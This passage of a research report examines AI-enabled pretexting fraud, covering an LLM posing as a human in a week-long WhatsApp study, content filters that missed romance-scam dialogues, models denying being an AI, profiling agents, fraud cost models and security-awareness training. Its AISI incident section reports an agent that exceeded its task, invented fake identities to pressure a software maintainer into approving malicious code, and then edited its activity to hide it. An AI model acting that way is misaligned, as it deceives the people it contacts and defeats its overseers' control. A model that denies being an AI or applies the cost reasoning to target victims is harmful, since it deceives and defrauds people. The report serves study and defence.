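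The result for compliance is less certain. The paper reports it only as percentages, 46 for the LLM and 18 for the human, which correspond most closely to 10 and 4 of the 22 participants. With so few people, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, at about 27 to 65 per cent for the LLM and about 7 to 39 per cent for the human.

Because the same people received both requests, the comparison depends on how many agreed to one and refused the other, not on whether these intervals overlap. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the LLM's, then six people complied only with the LLM and nobody complied only with the human. Chance would produce a split that uneven about 3 per cent of the time (2 × 0.5<sup>6</sup>). If nobody installed both apps, then ten complied only with the LLM and four only with the human, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 18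 per cent of the time. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant, but report no test for it and do not say how many people installed both.

The requests also differed. The human recommended a puzzle app, while the LLM recommended a productivity app. The LLM claimed to have helped improve the app, and had first mentioned this work two days earlier. Some of the LLM's success may be due to the app or to the reason it gave for asking.

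The human partners had only six hours of training and chatted as part of their ordinary jobs. The researchers acknowledge that a scammer with months of practice might do better. Participants also sent the LLM between 70 and 80 per cent of their messages, more than twice as many as they sent the human, and several praised it as a good listener. They may have trusted the LLM more simply because they got more attention from it. That would still help a fraudster, since an LLM can reply attentively to many people at once.

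The experiment made the pretext much easier because the university had introduced both partners and participants had agreed to talk every day. They did not have to wonder why a stranger was writing to them, whereas real scammers lose many targets at first contact. Even so, 10 of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out for lack of time or interest, and the researchers excluded them from the results. Counting them as refusals would lower compliance to about 31 per cent for the LLM and 13 per cent for the human.

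During the conversations, participants generally kept believing the false identity despite some obvious mistakes. The LLM forgot a participant's name and introduced itself a second time, and people accepted its excuse of being forgetful. A few participants had doubts, usually because it seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them decided it was human. One asked whether it was using AI to write its answers, and believed it when it said it was typing between work projects.

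After the week, the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI and asked which. Of the 22 participants, 20 chose correctly, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, with people reinterpreting oddities they had earlier explained away. The result also suggests that people with a reason to look could have noticed the signs during the week.

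### Why content filters missed the scam

Gressel and colleagues also tested three content filters, which developers use to screen messages for harmful material. They could not ethically send real scam conversations to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 dialogues, each covering a week of finding a target and building trust. Human experts checked 40 per cent of them for realism. The researchers counted a dialogue as flagged if any message in it set off the filter.

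| Filter | Romance-baiting flagged | Tax scams flagged | Ordinary chats flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 2.0% | 97.6% | 0.4% |
| Moderation API (OpenAI) | 18.8% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Perspective API (Google) | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The paper's headline figure for romance-baiting is 0.0 per cent because the researchers checked the flagged dialogues and judged every flag a mistake. One filter, for example, had classified an affectionate remark about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

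On that count, no filter recognised a scam. Mistaken flags could still be useful if scams attract more of them. OpenAI's filter flagged 47 of the romance-baiting dialogues and only one of the 250 ordinary chats. But this difference may just reflect length. The scam dialogues had 30 to 50 turns a day for seven days, and every message was another chance for an error.

OpenAI's and Google's filters look mainly for abuse and, unsurprisingly, missed fraud of every kind. Llama Guard 3 caught nearly all the tax scams, which use urgent and threatening language, but romance-baiting begins with friendly conversation. The dialogues also ended before the stage where scammers take the money, so the test cannot show whether a filter would have caught the fraud then, or whether a tool that followed the whole conversation would have caught it sooner.

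### Whether a model admits to being an AI

The woman could ask Sam outright whether it is human. Gressel and colleagues asked three models, each with the experiment's persona and instructions, five such questions 20 times each. In all 300 answers, the model kept up the pretence.

*RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers many more models and situations. The researchers asked 784 people in 49 countries to imagine conversations such as a customer service chat or an exchange on a dating site. Participants wrote or spoke what they would say next to find out whether the other party was an AI. The researchers then put the questions that asked this directly to 17 text models and six speech models, each playing a role in a similar conversation.

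The text models admitted to being an AI between 8 and 92 per cent of the time, and the speech models between 10 and 57 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-4o admitted it in 13 per cent of cases and its later GPT-5.1 in 86 per cent. The wording of the question accounted for 26 per cent of the variation among text answers, and the choice of model for 18 per cent. Models were less likely to admit it in scenarios that involved deceiving someone than in customer service, although none of the system prompts mentioned the subject.

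To measure the effect of the persona itself, the researchers gave different instructions to the three best text models and the three best speech models.

| Instructions to the model | Answers that admitted to being an AI |
|---|---|
| No role | 75–91% |
| A role, such as a customer service agent | 52–78% |
| An order to hide being an AI | 3–27% |

Giving a model a persona makes it less candid even when the operator has not asked it to hide anything. Telling it to stay in character made it less candid still, and ordering it to hide the truth had by far the largest effect. Claude Opus 4.6's rate of candour fell from nearly 90 per cent with no role to below 5 per cent. The figures in this table are not directly comparable with those for all 23 models, where the best text model reached 92 per cent while playing a role.

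In *Is This a Bot?*, Wynne tested eight leading models and found that all of them hid that they were AIs when the operator told them to. Seven also claimed to be human without that instruction when it helped them complete their task.

Most people would not hear the chatbot deny being an AI, because only 31 per cent of the replies that *RealityTest* collected asked directly whether it was one. The share was lower in dating scenarios, probably because the question could offend a real match. Another 18 per cent asked something personal, such as whether the other party was married, and 11 per cent requested something a machine might not manage, such as a video call. Over a third did not probe at all, though some of these people had misunderstood the task.

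If 31 per cent of people ask directly whether they are talking to an AI, and a model instructed to hide this admits it 27 per cent of the time, about 8 per cent of people would find out by asking directly (0.31 × 0.27). Indirect questions might reveal it to a few more. But the researchers had told everyone in this study to find out what they were talking to, and people who suspect nothing have no reason to ask.

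### Pretexts by telephone

In a phone call, a false identity also has to sound right, and replies have to come quickly. João Figueiredo and colleagues showed in 2024 that an automated caller could do both. Their system transcribed the other person's speech, had an LLM write a reply and read the reply aloud. In a controlled experiment with 240 people, many gave the caller sensitive information, including some whom the researchers had explicitly warned about fraudulent calls. Participants generally found the conversations realistic. The design is now mainly of historical interest, since newer models can process and produce speech directly.

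More recent studies of voice have tended to test parts of a pretext instead of a whole call. *RealityTest* cites a 2025 study in which listeners correctly identified AI-generated speech only 60 per cent of the time, and another in which they rated cloned voices as no less real than human ones. The four models in the benchmark that could handle both text and speech identified themselves as AI 1 to 10 percentage points less often in speech, although the spoken and written questions were not the same.

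People also tested the other party less in speech than in text. In the spoken replies, 4.5 per cent asked the other party to demonstrate some ability, compared with 14.5 per cent of the typed ones. None of these results shows how much a person would tell a current voice model that kept up a false identity through a long call.

### An agent that invented its own identities

Gressel and colleagues wrote their LLM's false identity for it. AISI's *Incident Report*, which the institute published in August 2026, describes an AI agent that created false identities without any instruction to do so. (An agent is a model that can use tools and work through many steps by itself.)

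The institute was testing how well seven models could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

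The agent had identities and knew something about its target, but it was asking the maintainer to approve code, which the maintainer could inspect and reject if it was bad, however trustworthy its author seemed. The participants who installed an app for their WhatsApp partner had much less evidence beyond the partner's word. AISI still warns that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people being vigilant.

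AISI found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the rate for Mythos 5 as nine of 43 runs. Most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity by one agent, so they were not 19 separate deceptions. ABC News' *AI models used fake identities to trick humans in cyberattack* (2026) reported that models from both companies had adopted fake identities, but AISI's later account of the most severe case (2026) attributes the fake accounts to Mythos 5.

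The conditions of the test made this behaviour more likely. AISI had allowed internet access, switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks and given the agents no specific instruction to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty task description made the challenge seem impossible to solve without going beyond the task. The faulty descriptions don't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also went beyond the task in runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

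*Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes two experts who drew different lessons. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," and was more worried about people who deliberately give capable agents the means to cause harm. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, noted that agents from several developers had chosen routes their operators had not authorised, which suggests the problem is hard to fix.

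It is also unclear whether the agent thought the maintainer was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

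## How far does AI make pretexting cheaper and more common?

A fraudster posing as a recruiter spends time or money on every target, including the many who never reply. So whether the fraudster targets the woman on the recruitment website depends on how much time or money it takes, as well as on how convincing Sam is.

### When an attempt pays

An attempt is worth making if

p × V > c

where p is the chance of success, V is what the fraudster gains from a success and c is the cost of the attempt. Dividing both sides by p shows that the target has to be worth more than c ÷ p.

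Suppose, using invented numbers, that one attempt in 100 succeeds. If a person does the talking and each attempt costs $10 in wages, the fraudster profits only if a success brings in more than $1,000 (10 ÷ 0.01). If software does it for $0.20 an attempt, that threshold falls to $20. Someone with $300 in the bank would be profitable to target only with software.

Low cost also makes up for a lack of skill. If each success is worth $1,000, the software breaks even by succeeding once in 5,000 attempts, so a fraudster might use it even if it were much worse than a person at winning trust.

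Poorer targets would still be less attractive than rich ones. At a 1 per cent success rate, each attempt using the software makes an average profit of $0.80 against people worth $100, and $99.80 against people worth $10,000. A fraudster who could make unlimited attempts would go after both groups, but one who was short of phone numbers or accounts would use them on the rich.

The best evidence on the cost of conversation comes from *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026), in which AI agents ran romance scams in a synthetic online environment. Medium-sized models that anyone can download cut the cost by more than 90 per cent compared with human labour. A 90 per cent cut would reduce the invented $10 to $1, and the minimum value of a target to $100. Very small models could not run the scams by themselves, and the safeguards of the most advanced models held. Because the test had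 no real victims, it measured the cost of an attempt but not its chance of success.

### The cost of knowing about the target

A message offering work is more believable if the recruiter knows that the woman receiving it has just left a warehouse job after twenty-six years, but somebody has to find that out first. When this research took a person several hours, it might have been worth doing for a company's finance director, but rarely for a warehouse worker.

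AI agents weaken this protection, according to Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*. They built an agent that compiles a dossier on a person from online sources anyone can query. When it answered intrusive questions about consenting volunteers, it matched professional investigators at one-eighteenth of the cost.

The Russian press report *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026) gives the details of that comparison. Three private investigators, who charged an average of $72 an hour, tried to answer 88 questions about seven volunteers' families, relationships and homes. They got 55 per cent right, at an average cost of $284 per investigation. The agent reached the same score for $16, and got 78 per cent right when its average budget rose to $70. It also answered 15 questions that none of the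 investigators could answer.

Research is worth paying for if it raises the chance of success by enough:

(p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>) × V > r

Here p<sub>0</sub> is the chance of success without research, p<sub>1</sub> is the chance with it, and r is what the research costs. Suppose, as another invented example, that research raises the success rate from 1 to 5 per cent. If the research costs $284, it pays only when the target is worth more than $7,100 to the fraudster. At $16, that threshold falls to $400. Many more people are then worth researching, but $16 is still 80 times the invented cost of an automated conversation. A fraudster would probably approach most people with a generic story and pay for research only on those who replied or looked wealthy.

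The comparison with investigators was small and covered only online research. The investigators could use paid databases and AI tools, but could not interview witnesses or visit places, as they normally might. They spent only about four hours on each person, so the agent's higher score at $70 doesn't show that it would beat an investigator with more time.

In a larger part of the study, the agent wrote dossiers on about 140 volunteers, at roughly $100 each. The 89 who read theirs and answered a questionnaire rated the accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average. About 80 per cent found at least one fact that they thought was extremely hard to discover. Some dossiers contained home addresses, and one revealed that two of the volunteer's relationships had overlapped. The volunteers guessed that a person would need a median of 30 hours to do the same work, which would cost about $2,160 at the investigators'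 rate.

Of the volunteers, 97 per cent also found at least one mistake. In one dossier, the agent had mistaken the family cat's Facebook page for that of the volunteer's sister. A recruiter who mentioned that sister would give the pretext away. But the dossiers averaged 12,800 words, and in the 20 that were checked closely, only about 3 per cent of the statements were false. A pretext needs just a few facts, so most pretexts would contain no errors if the fraudster picked the facts at random.

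People may not be able to make themselves much more expensive to investigate. A Chinese press account, 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), describes a test in which the researchers planted false details about one volunteer online, including an invented girlfriend. The agent concluded that someone was deliberately obscuring the facts. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, raising the agent's spending by 5 per cent.

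Paleka and colleagues did not use the dossiers to deceive anyone, so the extent to which researching a target improves a pretext remains unknown. Tailoring messages to individuals did not help in the AI Security Institute's political experiments, but personal facts could matter more to a fraudster, who can use them to make a false identity believable.

### What criminals use AI for

In most of the cases AI developers have described, people run the fraud and use AI for some of the work. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* summarises OpenAI's cases, in which fraudsters used the models to help with drafting, translation, inventing personas and internal coordination. This matches what insiders told Gressel and colleagues about romance-baiting operations.

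The Reuters report *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (Sophia, 2026) describes one of OpenAI's cases, a fake dating service for men in Indonesia. The operators used ChatGPT to write advertisements and promotional text, then pressed the men who joined to complete tasks that required large payments. OpenAI estimates that the scheme defrauded hundreds of people a month. Other accounts used OpenAI's models to pose as law firms, real lawyers and US law enforcement. They approached people who had already lost money to fraud and so had good reason to want a lawyer.

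AI can also give a job applicant a false identity. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) cites reports that state-linked groups have used AI to get people hired as IT workers in Western companies.

Cases in which AI runs the conversation are rarer in these reports. The clearest is a network of fake dating apps, which Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists among the operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps* reports that more than 4,700 AI personas interacted with 25,000 people. An unknown share of those people lost money, while OpenAI's figure for Indonesia is an estimate of actual victims, so we can't tell from these numbers which scheme did more harm. Help Net Security reports that the Indonesian scheme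 was also partly automated.

These cases show that criminals use AI in pretexts, but not how often. Anthropic writes that its examples are the most notable and novel activity it has found, and are not typical. Developers also see only what happens on their own services, so their records miss fraudsters who run downloaded models on private computers. Francis and colleagues found that such models are best suited to the job.

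The cases also complicate the finding that the most advanced models' safeguards held. A model may refuse to run a whole scam but still write an advertisement for what looks like an ordinary dating service. The operator can then save money on that part of the work, even if people have to do the rest.

### What fraud statistics leave out

Americans reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, 27 per cent more than in 2024, according to Federal Trade Commission figures cited in *Experian links AI adoption to rising fraud exposure in latest report* (Apetrei, 2026). KSL reports that losses to romance scams rose by 38 per cent. Neither figure separates fraud that used AI from fraud that didn't.

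Estimates of AI's share are much smaller. *AI investment scams cost Americans $632 million* (Chowdhury, 2026) puts losses to those scams at $632 million in 2025, and *Scammers Are Weaponizing AI For Their Nefarious Goals* (Sohail, 2026) puts US losses to all AI-related scams at close to $1 billion. Total losses rose by 27 per cent, or about $3.4 billion, so even if the whole $1 billion were new in 2025, it would explain less than a third of the rise. This comparison is rough because the figures may not cover the same kinds of fraud.

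The true share could be higher or lower. A victim cannot usually tell that a scammer used a chatbot to translate messages, so many such cases will go uncounted. Other victims may blame AI for a scam that people ran without it.

Losses are also a poor measure of how common pretexting is, because they leave out failed attempts. Surveys seem to miss most of those too. Apetrei describes Experian research in which close to one in five people had lost money to online fraud in the past year, while 15 per cent said an attempt against them had been stopped before they lost any. If only one attempt in 100 succeeds, failures should outnumber successes by 99 to 1. People probably don't remember or report the messages they ignored.

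Under the cost model, if AI makes poorer people worth targeting, the number of victims should rise faster than the amount stolen, and the average loss should fall. Total losses alone would not show this change. Statistics that sorted cases by size of loss could test for it, though other changes in fraud might produce the same pattern.

### Persuasion in the laboratory and outside it

AI might make pretexting attempts cheap without making many of them succeed. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) argues that AI systems beat professional persuaders in experiments but probably not in the real world. Linch's best guess is that their real-world persuasiveness is somewhere between that of an average person and that of an average professional, such as a salesperson.

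The strongest laboratory evidence in the article comes from four experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues published in June 2026. AI systems had 8 to 15 minutes to change people's minds on a set topic, and did better than ordinary people, professional canvassers and expert debaters. The debaters matched the AI only after the researchers coached them and limited the AI's messages to the length of the debaters' own. In another of the experiments, AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for a charity. But the donations were less than a pound, and people may give away a few pence more readily than their savings.

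Linch gives more weight to what has happened outside the laboratory, where AI persuasion seems to have had less effect and to be less common than professional-level skill would suggest. Tadepalli reached a similar conclusion. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026), an Oxford researcher also argues that turning this ability into real-world influence may be harder.

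This argument is weaker for pretexting than for open persuasion. A political campaign that changed many minds would probably show up in polls, but pretexting works because the target doesn't notice the false identity. Simon also distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine, from manipulation, which deceives them. Pretexting is manipulation, and researchers can test it only within ethical limits that criminals ignore.

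One experiment outside the laboratory suggests that those limits matter. Researchers in Zurich secretly had GPT-4o post on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. Linch reports that the model's accounts did better than about 98 per cent of real users. The same model had done better than about 78 per cent of people in OpenAI's own test, where paid raters judged written arguments. The two tests measured success differently, so the gap between their results is only suggestive. The model also invented identities on Reddit, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, which may have helped it.

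Cheap attempts can also be profitable without professional skill. If the software in the first example succeeded only a tenth as often as a person, or once in 1,000 attempts, it would still break even on targets worth $200, compared with $1,000 for the human fraudster. That advantage depends on conversation being the only cost.

### The costs that remain

A fraudster also has to reach people, keep accounts open and turn what they learn into money. Adding these costs changes the condition to

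p × (V − k) > c + a + b

where a is the cost of reaching one person, b is each attempt's share of the cost of an account, and k is the cost of turning one success into money. The table shows the minimum value of a target at a 1 per cent success rate, adding one invented cost at a time.

| Costs included | Human attempt | Automated attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation ($10 or $0.20) | $1,000 | $20 |
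| Also $2 to reach each person | $1,200 | $220 |
| Also $0.50 for each attempt's share of an account | $1,250 | $270 |
| Also $50 to turn each success into money | $1,300 | $320 |

When conversation is the only cost, automation cuts the minimum to a fiftieth of its original level. With the other costs included, the minimum falls to about a quarter, because software does not reduce those costs in this example.

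Real cases suggest that reaching people is a substantial cost. Help Net Security's summary of OpenAI's cases says their impact depended on account reach and distribution systems. The operators of the Indonesian scheme had to advertise for victims even though ChatGPT could write to them for almost nothing. A fake dating app makes first contact easier because its users have come to meet strangers, but the operator still has to get people to install it. AI can reduce this cost by writing the advertisements, though someone usually has to pay to show them.

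Closing accounts is a weaker barrier than it seems. OpenAI and Anthropic both acted against the schemes they found, but by then the Indonesian one had probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, and the dating-app personas had talked to 25,000. A fraudster with a downloaded model doesn't need an account with an AI company, but would still need phone numbers or profiles on other companies' services, and would have to replace them after each ban. If a $5 account on one of those services lasts for ten conversations, it adds $0.50 per conversation, as in the table. If the platform closes it after two, it adds $2.50, and the minimum value of an automated target rises from $320 to $520. The operators of the fake dating apps avoided part of this problem because they owned the apps where the conversations happened.

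In some frauds, turning information into money is the hardest part to automate, while others barely require that step. Details such as the woman's employer and back injury are worth little until someone uses them in a further deception. In the romance-baiting gangs, senior staff take over when it is time to collect the money. If they can handle only ten victims a week, software that finds a hundred willing ones lets them choose the richest ten, which gives poorer people some protection. The Indonesian scheme had less need to convert information into money because it asked victims for payments directly, though its operators still needed a way to receive them.

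These remaining costs also make doubts about real-world persuasion more important. If the software succeeded only a tenth as often as a person, the full set of costs would raise its minimum target from $320 to $2,750, more than twice the human fraudster's $1,300. On these numbers, it must succeed at least about a fifth as often as a person to make anyone new worth targeting. The LLM outperformed its human rivals in the week-long WhatsApp trial, but the university had already made the introductions.

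## Which lessons from security awareness research still apply?

If software makes pretexts easy to produce, more people will have to resist them. Security awareness training is meant to prepare them, and researchers have tested it against requests made in person, by phone and by email. The training often helped only a little or only briefly, and LLMs have since removed some of the warning signs it taught. Rules that protect people even when they suspect nothing have held up better, although researchers have tested them less.

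### Requests in person and by phone

*The persuasion and security awareness experiment* (Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, 2015) is one of the few experiments on pretexting itself. At the University of Twente in the Netherlands, 31 people playing offenders visited 118 employees in their offices and asked for their keys. The researchers had told a random half of the employees about social engineering and how to counter it. Of those, 37.0 per cent handed over their keys, compared with 62.5 per cent of the rest.

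The percentages come from small groups (20 of 54 people and 40 of 64), so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 43 percentage points. Half of the offenders also tried to convey authority, but this made no significant difference. More than a third of the employees who had received the information still gave a stranger their key.

A second experiment tested how long such training lasts. In *Telephone-based social engineering attacks* (Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, 2016), four students phoned 48 academic staff, told them their computers were sending spam, and asked them to download and run a program. One or two weeks earlier, some staff had received a leaflet on phone scams and a card holder with the words "Beware of scams. Verify all requests. Report all incidents."

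| Training | Ran the program | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None that they could recall | 12 of 26 | 46% |
| One week earlier | 1 of 11 | 9% |
| Two weeks earlier | 6 of 11 | 55% |

The training seems to have worked for a week and then stopped, but the groups were very small. The researchers report that the one-week group differed significantly from each of the others (p = 0.031 and 0.022). Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small groups, gives p ≈ 0.06 for both comparisons.

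The researchers also counted anyone who could not recall the leaflet or card holder as untrained, so the six people who complied after two weeks remembered the training and ran the program anyway. They may not have thought of it during the call, or they may not have connected a scam leaflet with someone who was offering to help. Bullée summarises these experiments in *Psychological manipulation*, an article for the British security research centre CREST, and says the caller relied on reciprocity. A person who has just received a useful warning may feel obliged to cooperate.

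People underestimate how easily they can be persuaded. The article describes a survey of Dutch academics in which nobody said they would install software for an unknown caller, and 3 per cent said they would give a stranger their key. In the experiments, 40 per cent installed the software and 59 per cent handed over the key. People this confident have little reason to pay attention to training.

*Priming and warnings are not effective to prevent social engineering attacks* (Junger, Montoya and Overink, 2017) studied disclosure of information, rather than compliance with a request such as handing over a key. The researchers asked visitors to the shopping district of a medium-sized Dutch town for their email address, nine of the 18 digits of their bank account number and, if they shopped online, what they had bought and where.

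Of the people asked, 79.1 per cent gave an email address and 43.5 per cent gave bank digits. About nine in ten of the online shoppers named the product and the shop. These figures count everyone who filled in an answer, and some may have made theirs up, as many participants did with the blunter data-collecting chatbots.

The study also tested two quick ways of making people more careful: priming them with questions that brought cyberattacks to mind, and warning them not to disclose personal information. Neither reduced disclosure, and there were signs that the warning increased it.

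Priming did have an effect in the study by John and colleagues. A frivolous survey design drew extra admissions out of people, but not out of those who had first done a phishing task. That task gave them practice in spotting deception, which may be more effective than answering questions about it. But the Dutch shoppers are a closer match for the woman talking to Sam, because they were answering ordinary questions in an ordinary setting.

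### Phishing training at work

The largest trials of security training concern email. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports a 15-month experiment with 14,733 employees of a company whose businesses include logistics, finance and transport. The company sent each employee eight fake phishing emails. Employees failed if they took a dangerous step, such as entering a password on the linked website or enabling hidden code in an attachment. Half the employees, chosen at random, saw a training page whenever they failed, but they didn't have to read it.

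Employees in the training half failed on about 4.6 per cent of the emails they received (2,730 times), and those in the other half on about 3.7 per cent (2,155 times), so the training appears to have increased failures. One possible reason is false reassurance. In a questionnaire that 151 employees completed, 43 per cent of those who remembered the page said that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40 per cent said that the company was protecting them from bad emails.

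Warnings above the emails worked much better. Employees who saw no warnings failed 2,994 times. A group of about the same size that saw short warnings failed 998 times, and another that saw warnings listing the reasons for suspicion failed 893 times. The difference between the short and detailed warnings was not significant. But the company put these warnings only on its own fake emails, so employees may have learned that a warning always meant a fake. A real filter would also flag some genuine messages, and people might start to ignore it.

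In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) found a slightly better result for training at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare provider. Over eight months, 19,789 employees received fake phishing emails. Those who clicked the link saw one of four kinds of training page or, in the control group, an error message. On average, the failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower in the trained groups than in the control group.

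The content of the email mattered far more. When the message was about an Outlook password, 1.8 per cent of recipients clicked, compared with 30.8 per cent when it was about holiday policy. By the end, 56 per cent of employees had failed at least once, including hundreds who had avoided the first seven emails and failed on the eighth.

A gain of 1.7 points gives an organisation little protection if an attacker needs only one person to fail. Suppose an attacker writes to 20 employees, each of whom has a 10 per cent chance of clicking, independently of the others. The chance that at least one clicks is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or 88 per cent. If training cuts each person's chance to 8.3 per cent, the chance that at least one clicks is still 82 per cent.

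More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 per cent of them. Those who had completed an interactive exercise were 19 per cent less likely to fail a later test than those who had received one without finishing it. This suggests that the exercise itself taught them something. Finishers may also be more careful people, but employees who finished a static page did no better than those who closed it.

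Employees who had taken the annual security course within the past month failed about as often as those who were overdue to take it again. The course was compulsory, so inattention to optional pages cannot explain this result.

Smaller experiments have produced more favourable results. The meta-analysis *Effectiveness of social engineering interventions over time* covers research from 2015 to 2021 and reports an average benefit of about half a standard deviation, conventionally a medium effect. Ho and colleagues suggest that laboratory studies find larger benefits because volunteers pay attention. In one such study, participants spent 15 minutes on the material. Training may therefore help people who engage with it but show smaller benefits in workplace trials because most participants do not.

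Phishing emails are also an imperfect guide to pretexting. The eight emails in the trial by Lain and colleagues imitated mass campaigns and were not tailored to individuals. A ninth, which imitated a fraud in the chief executive's name, would have been closer to a pretext, but the company cancelled it because it caused confusion.

### How long education lasts

The best evidence on how the effects of education fade comes from a trial about investment fraud. *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?* (Burke, Kieffer and colleagues, 2021) reports on 1,976 US adults who watched a three-minute video, read the same information as text or received no education. The material described five techniques fraudsters use: promising exorbitant returns, posing as experts, claiming that many people have already invested, creating urgency, and offering gifts that make people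 feel obliged.

Participants then rated how likely they would be to invest in two fraudulent offers and a legitimate one, from 1 to 10. For the fraudulent offers, the average was 5.4 without education, 3.2 after the video and 3.0 after the text. Interest in the legitimate offer fell much less, from 5.1 to 4.8 after the video and 4.5 after the text. The education therefore made people better at telling the offers apart and only slightly more wary of investing in general. This matters for chatbots too, since advice that scared people away from useful ones would also do harm.

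Six months later, the benefit had almost disappeared. People who had seen only the video or only the text rated fraudulent offers at 5.7 and 5.6, compared with 5.8 for those without education. A randomly chosen half of the educated participants were due to get a reminder after three months, in the format they had not yet seen, and their average rating was 5.2. The reminder therefore preserved roughly a quarter of the original effect for three months. In the journal version, Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2022) conclude that effects last six months "if, and only if" people receive a reminder.

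The reminder had no detectable effect on the third of participants with the lowest scores on cognitive tests. Six months later, those in this group who had received only the text were less likely to expect a loss from the fraudulent offers than those who had received no educational material. Written advice could therefore leave some people worse off. All these ratings were hypothetical, since nobody invested any money.

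Other studies differ on how quickly the effect of education wears off. Burke and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment in which a phone call warning past fraud victims about a scam still made them more resistant two to four weeks later, especially to the scam it had described. In studies reviewed by Ho and colleagues, security quiz scores fell back to their original level within four or five months, or in one case within a month. At Twente, the benefit seems to have disappeared within two weeks.

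Reminders may account for much of the benefit that organisations credit to training. Ho and colleagues describe a later experiment by Lain's team in which training reduced failures slightly, but so did emails that only warned employees of consequences if they failed again. CREST recommends regular training with fresh material because simply repeating the same reminder could be counterproductive.

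### Training against chatbots

Inoculation exposes people to a weakened form of manipulation before they meet the real thing, and is meant to make training last longer. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes applying it to AI by letting people experience how AI systems fail as well as telling them about it. The proposal draws on a 2010 meta-analysis in which inoculation also protected people against arguments it had not covered. If the same held for chatbots, people would not need a separate lesson for every persona. The finding may not carry over, though, because that research was about resisting arguments, and a chatbot that asks about someone's job is not making one.

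Practice with simulated scams is closer to the problem of chatbots drawing out sensitive information. *ImmuniFraug* (2026) describes a system in which an LLM plays a fraudster, puts emotional pressure on a student and afterwards explains the tactics it used. In a controlled study, the system improved students' recognition of fraud. An LLM can also vary the scam each time, which would help with stale reminders. Fraud is still easier to recognise in an exercise than in daily life, because the student knows to expect it.

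A simple warning can also help against an LLM that tries to change people's minds. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a general warning shown before the conversation gave participants some protection compared with a control group that saw no warning. However, the studies measured changes in belief, not disclosure of sensitive information, and in the automated phone calls of 2024 some people gave away such information despite an explicit warning about fraud.

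*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a trial that compares teaching people about manipulative chatbot behaviour in advance with alerting them during the conversation. Some of those taught in advance also do a drafting exercise, to test whether active practice adds anything to a briefing. The survey at the end covers awareness of manipulation, trust in AI and susceptibility to misinformation, but not how much people disclose.

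### Warning signs that no longer help

Much security awareness training teaches people to recognise a suspicious message. According to *Unpacking Spear Phishing Susceptibility*, people judge whether an email is genuine by its address, design and language. Language used to be a reasonable clue, because many fraudsters wrote badly in their victims' languages, but the insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed now use ChatGPT to translate and polish their messages. Mistakes don't reliably indicate a human either, since the LLM in that team's WhatsApp experiment made small typos on purpose.

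The advice to distrust generic messages has a similar problem. *UT researcher attacks colleagues* (University of Twente, 2017) describes another experiment by Bullée, in which almost 600 employees received an email asking for personal details. The request worked on 19.3 per cent of those who got a generic greeting and 28.9 per cent of those whose email used their name. Adding a name made the attack about one and a half times as likely to succeed, and the agent built by Paleka and colleagues can find out much more than a name. Personal details are no longer a reason to trust a message, though a generic message may still deserve suspicion.

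The number on a phone's display is weak proof of who is calling. *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* reports that faking the caller's number is "incredibly effective" in phone scams. A familiar voice is also weaker evidence than it used to be, because listeners in one study rated cloned voices as no less real than human ones.

Some warning signs, including the five techniques in the trial by Burke and colleagues, concern what a person wants rather than how they write. An LLM's perfect grammar does not make an exorbitant return more plausible, so that lesson still applies. But a fraudster can delay the suspicious part until the victim trusts them, as romance-baiting gangs do.

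Burda argues in a doctoral thesis that social engineering exploits universal human weaknesses that training cannot easily fix. The workplace trials broadly support that view, which is a reason to prefer defences that still work after someone has been deceived.

### Defences that do not rely on suspicion

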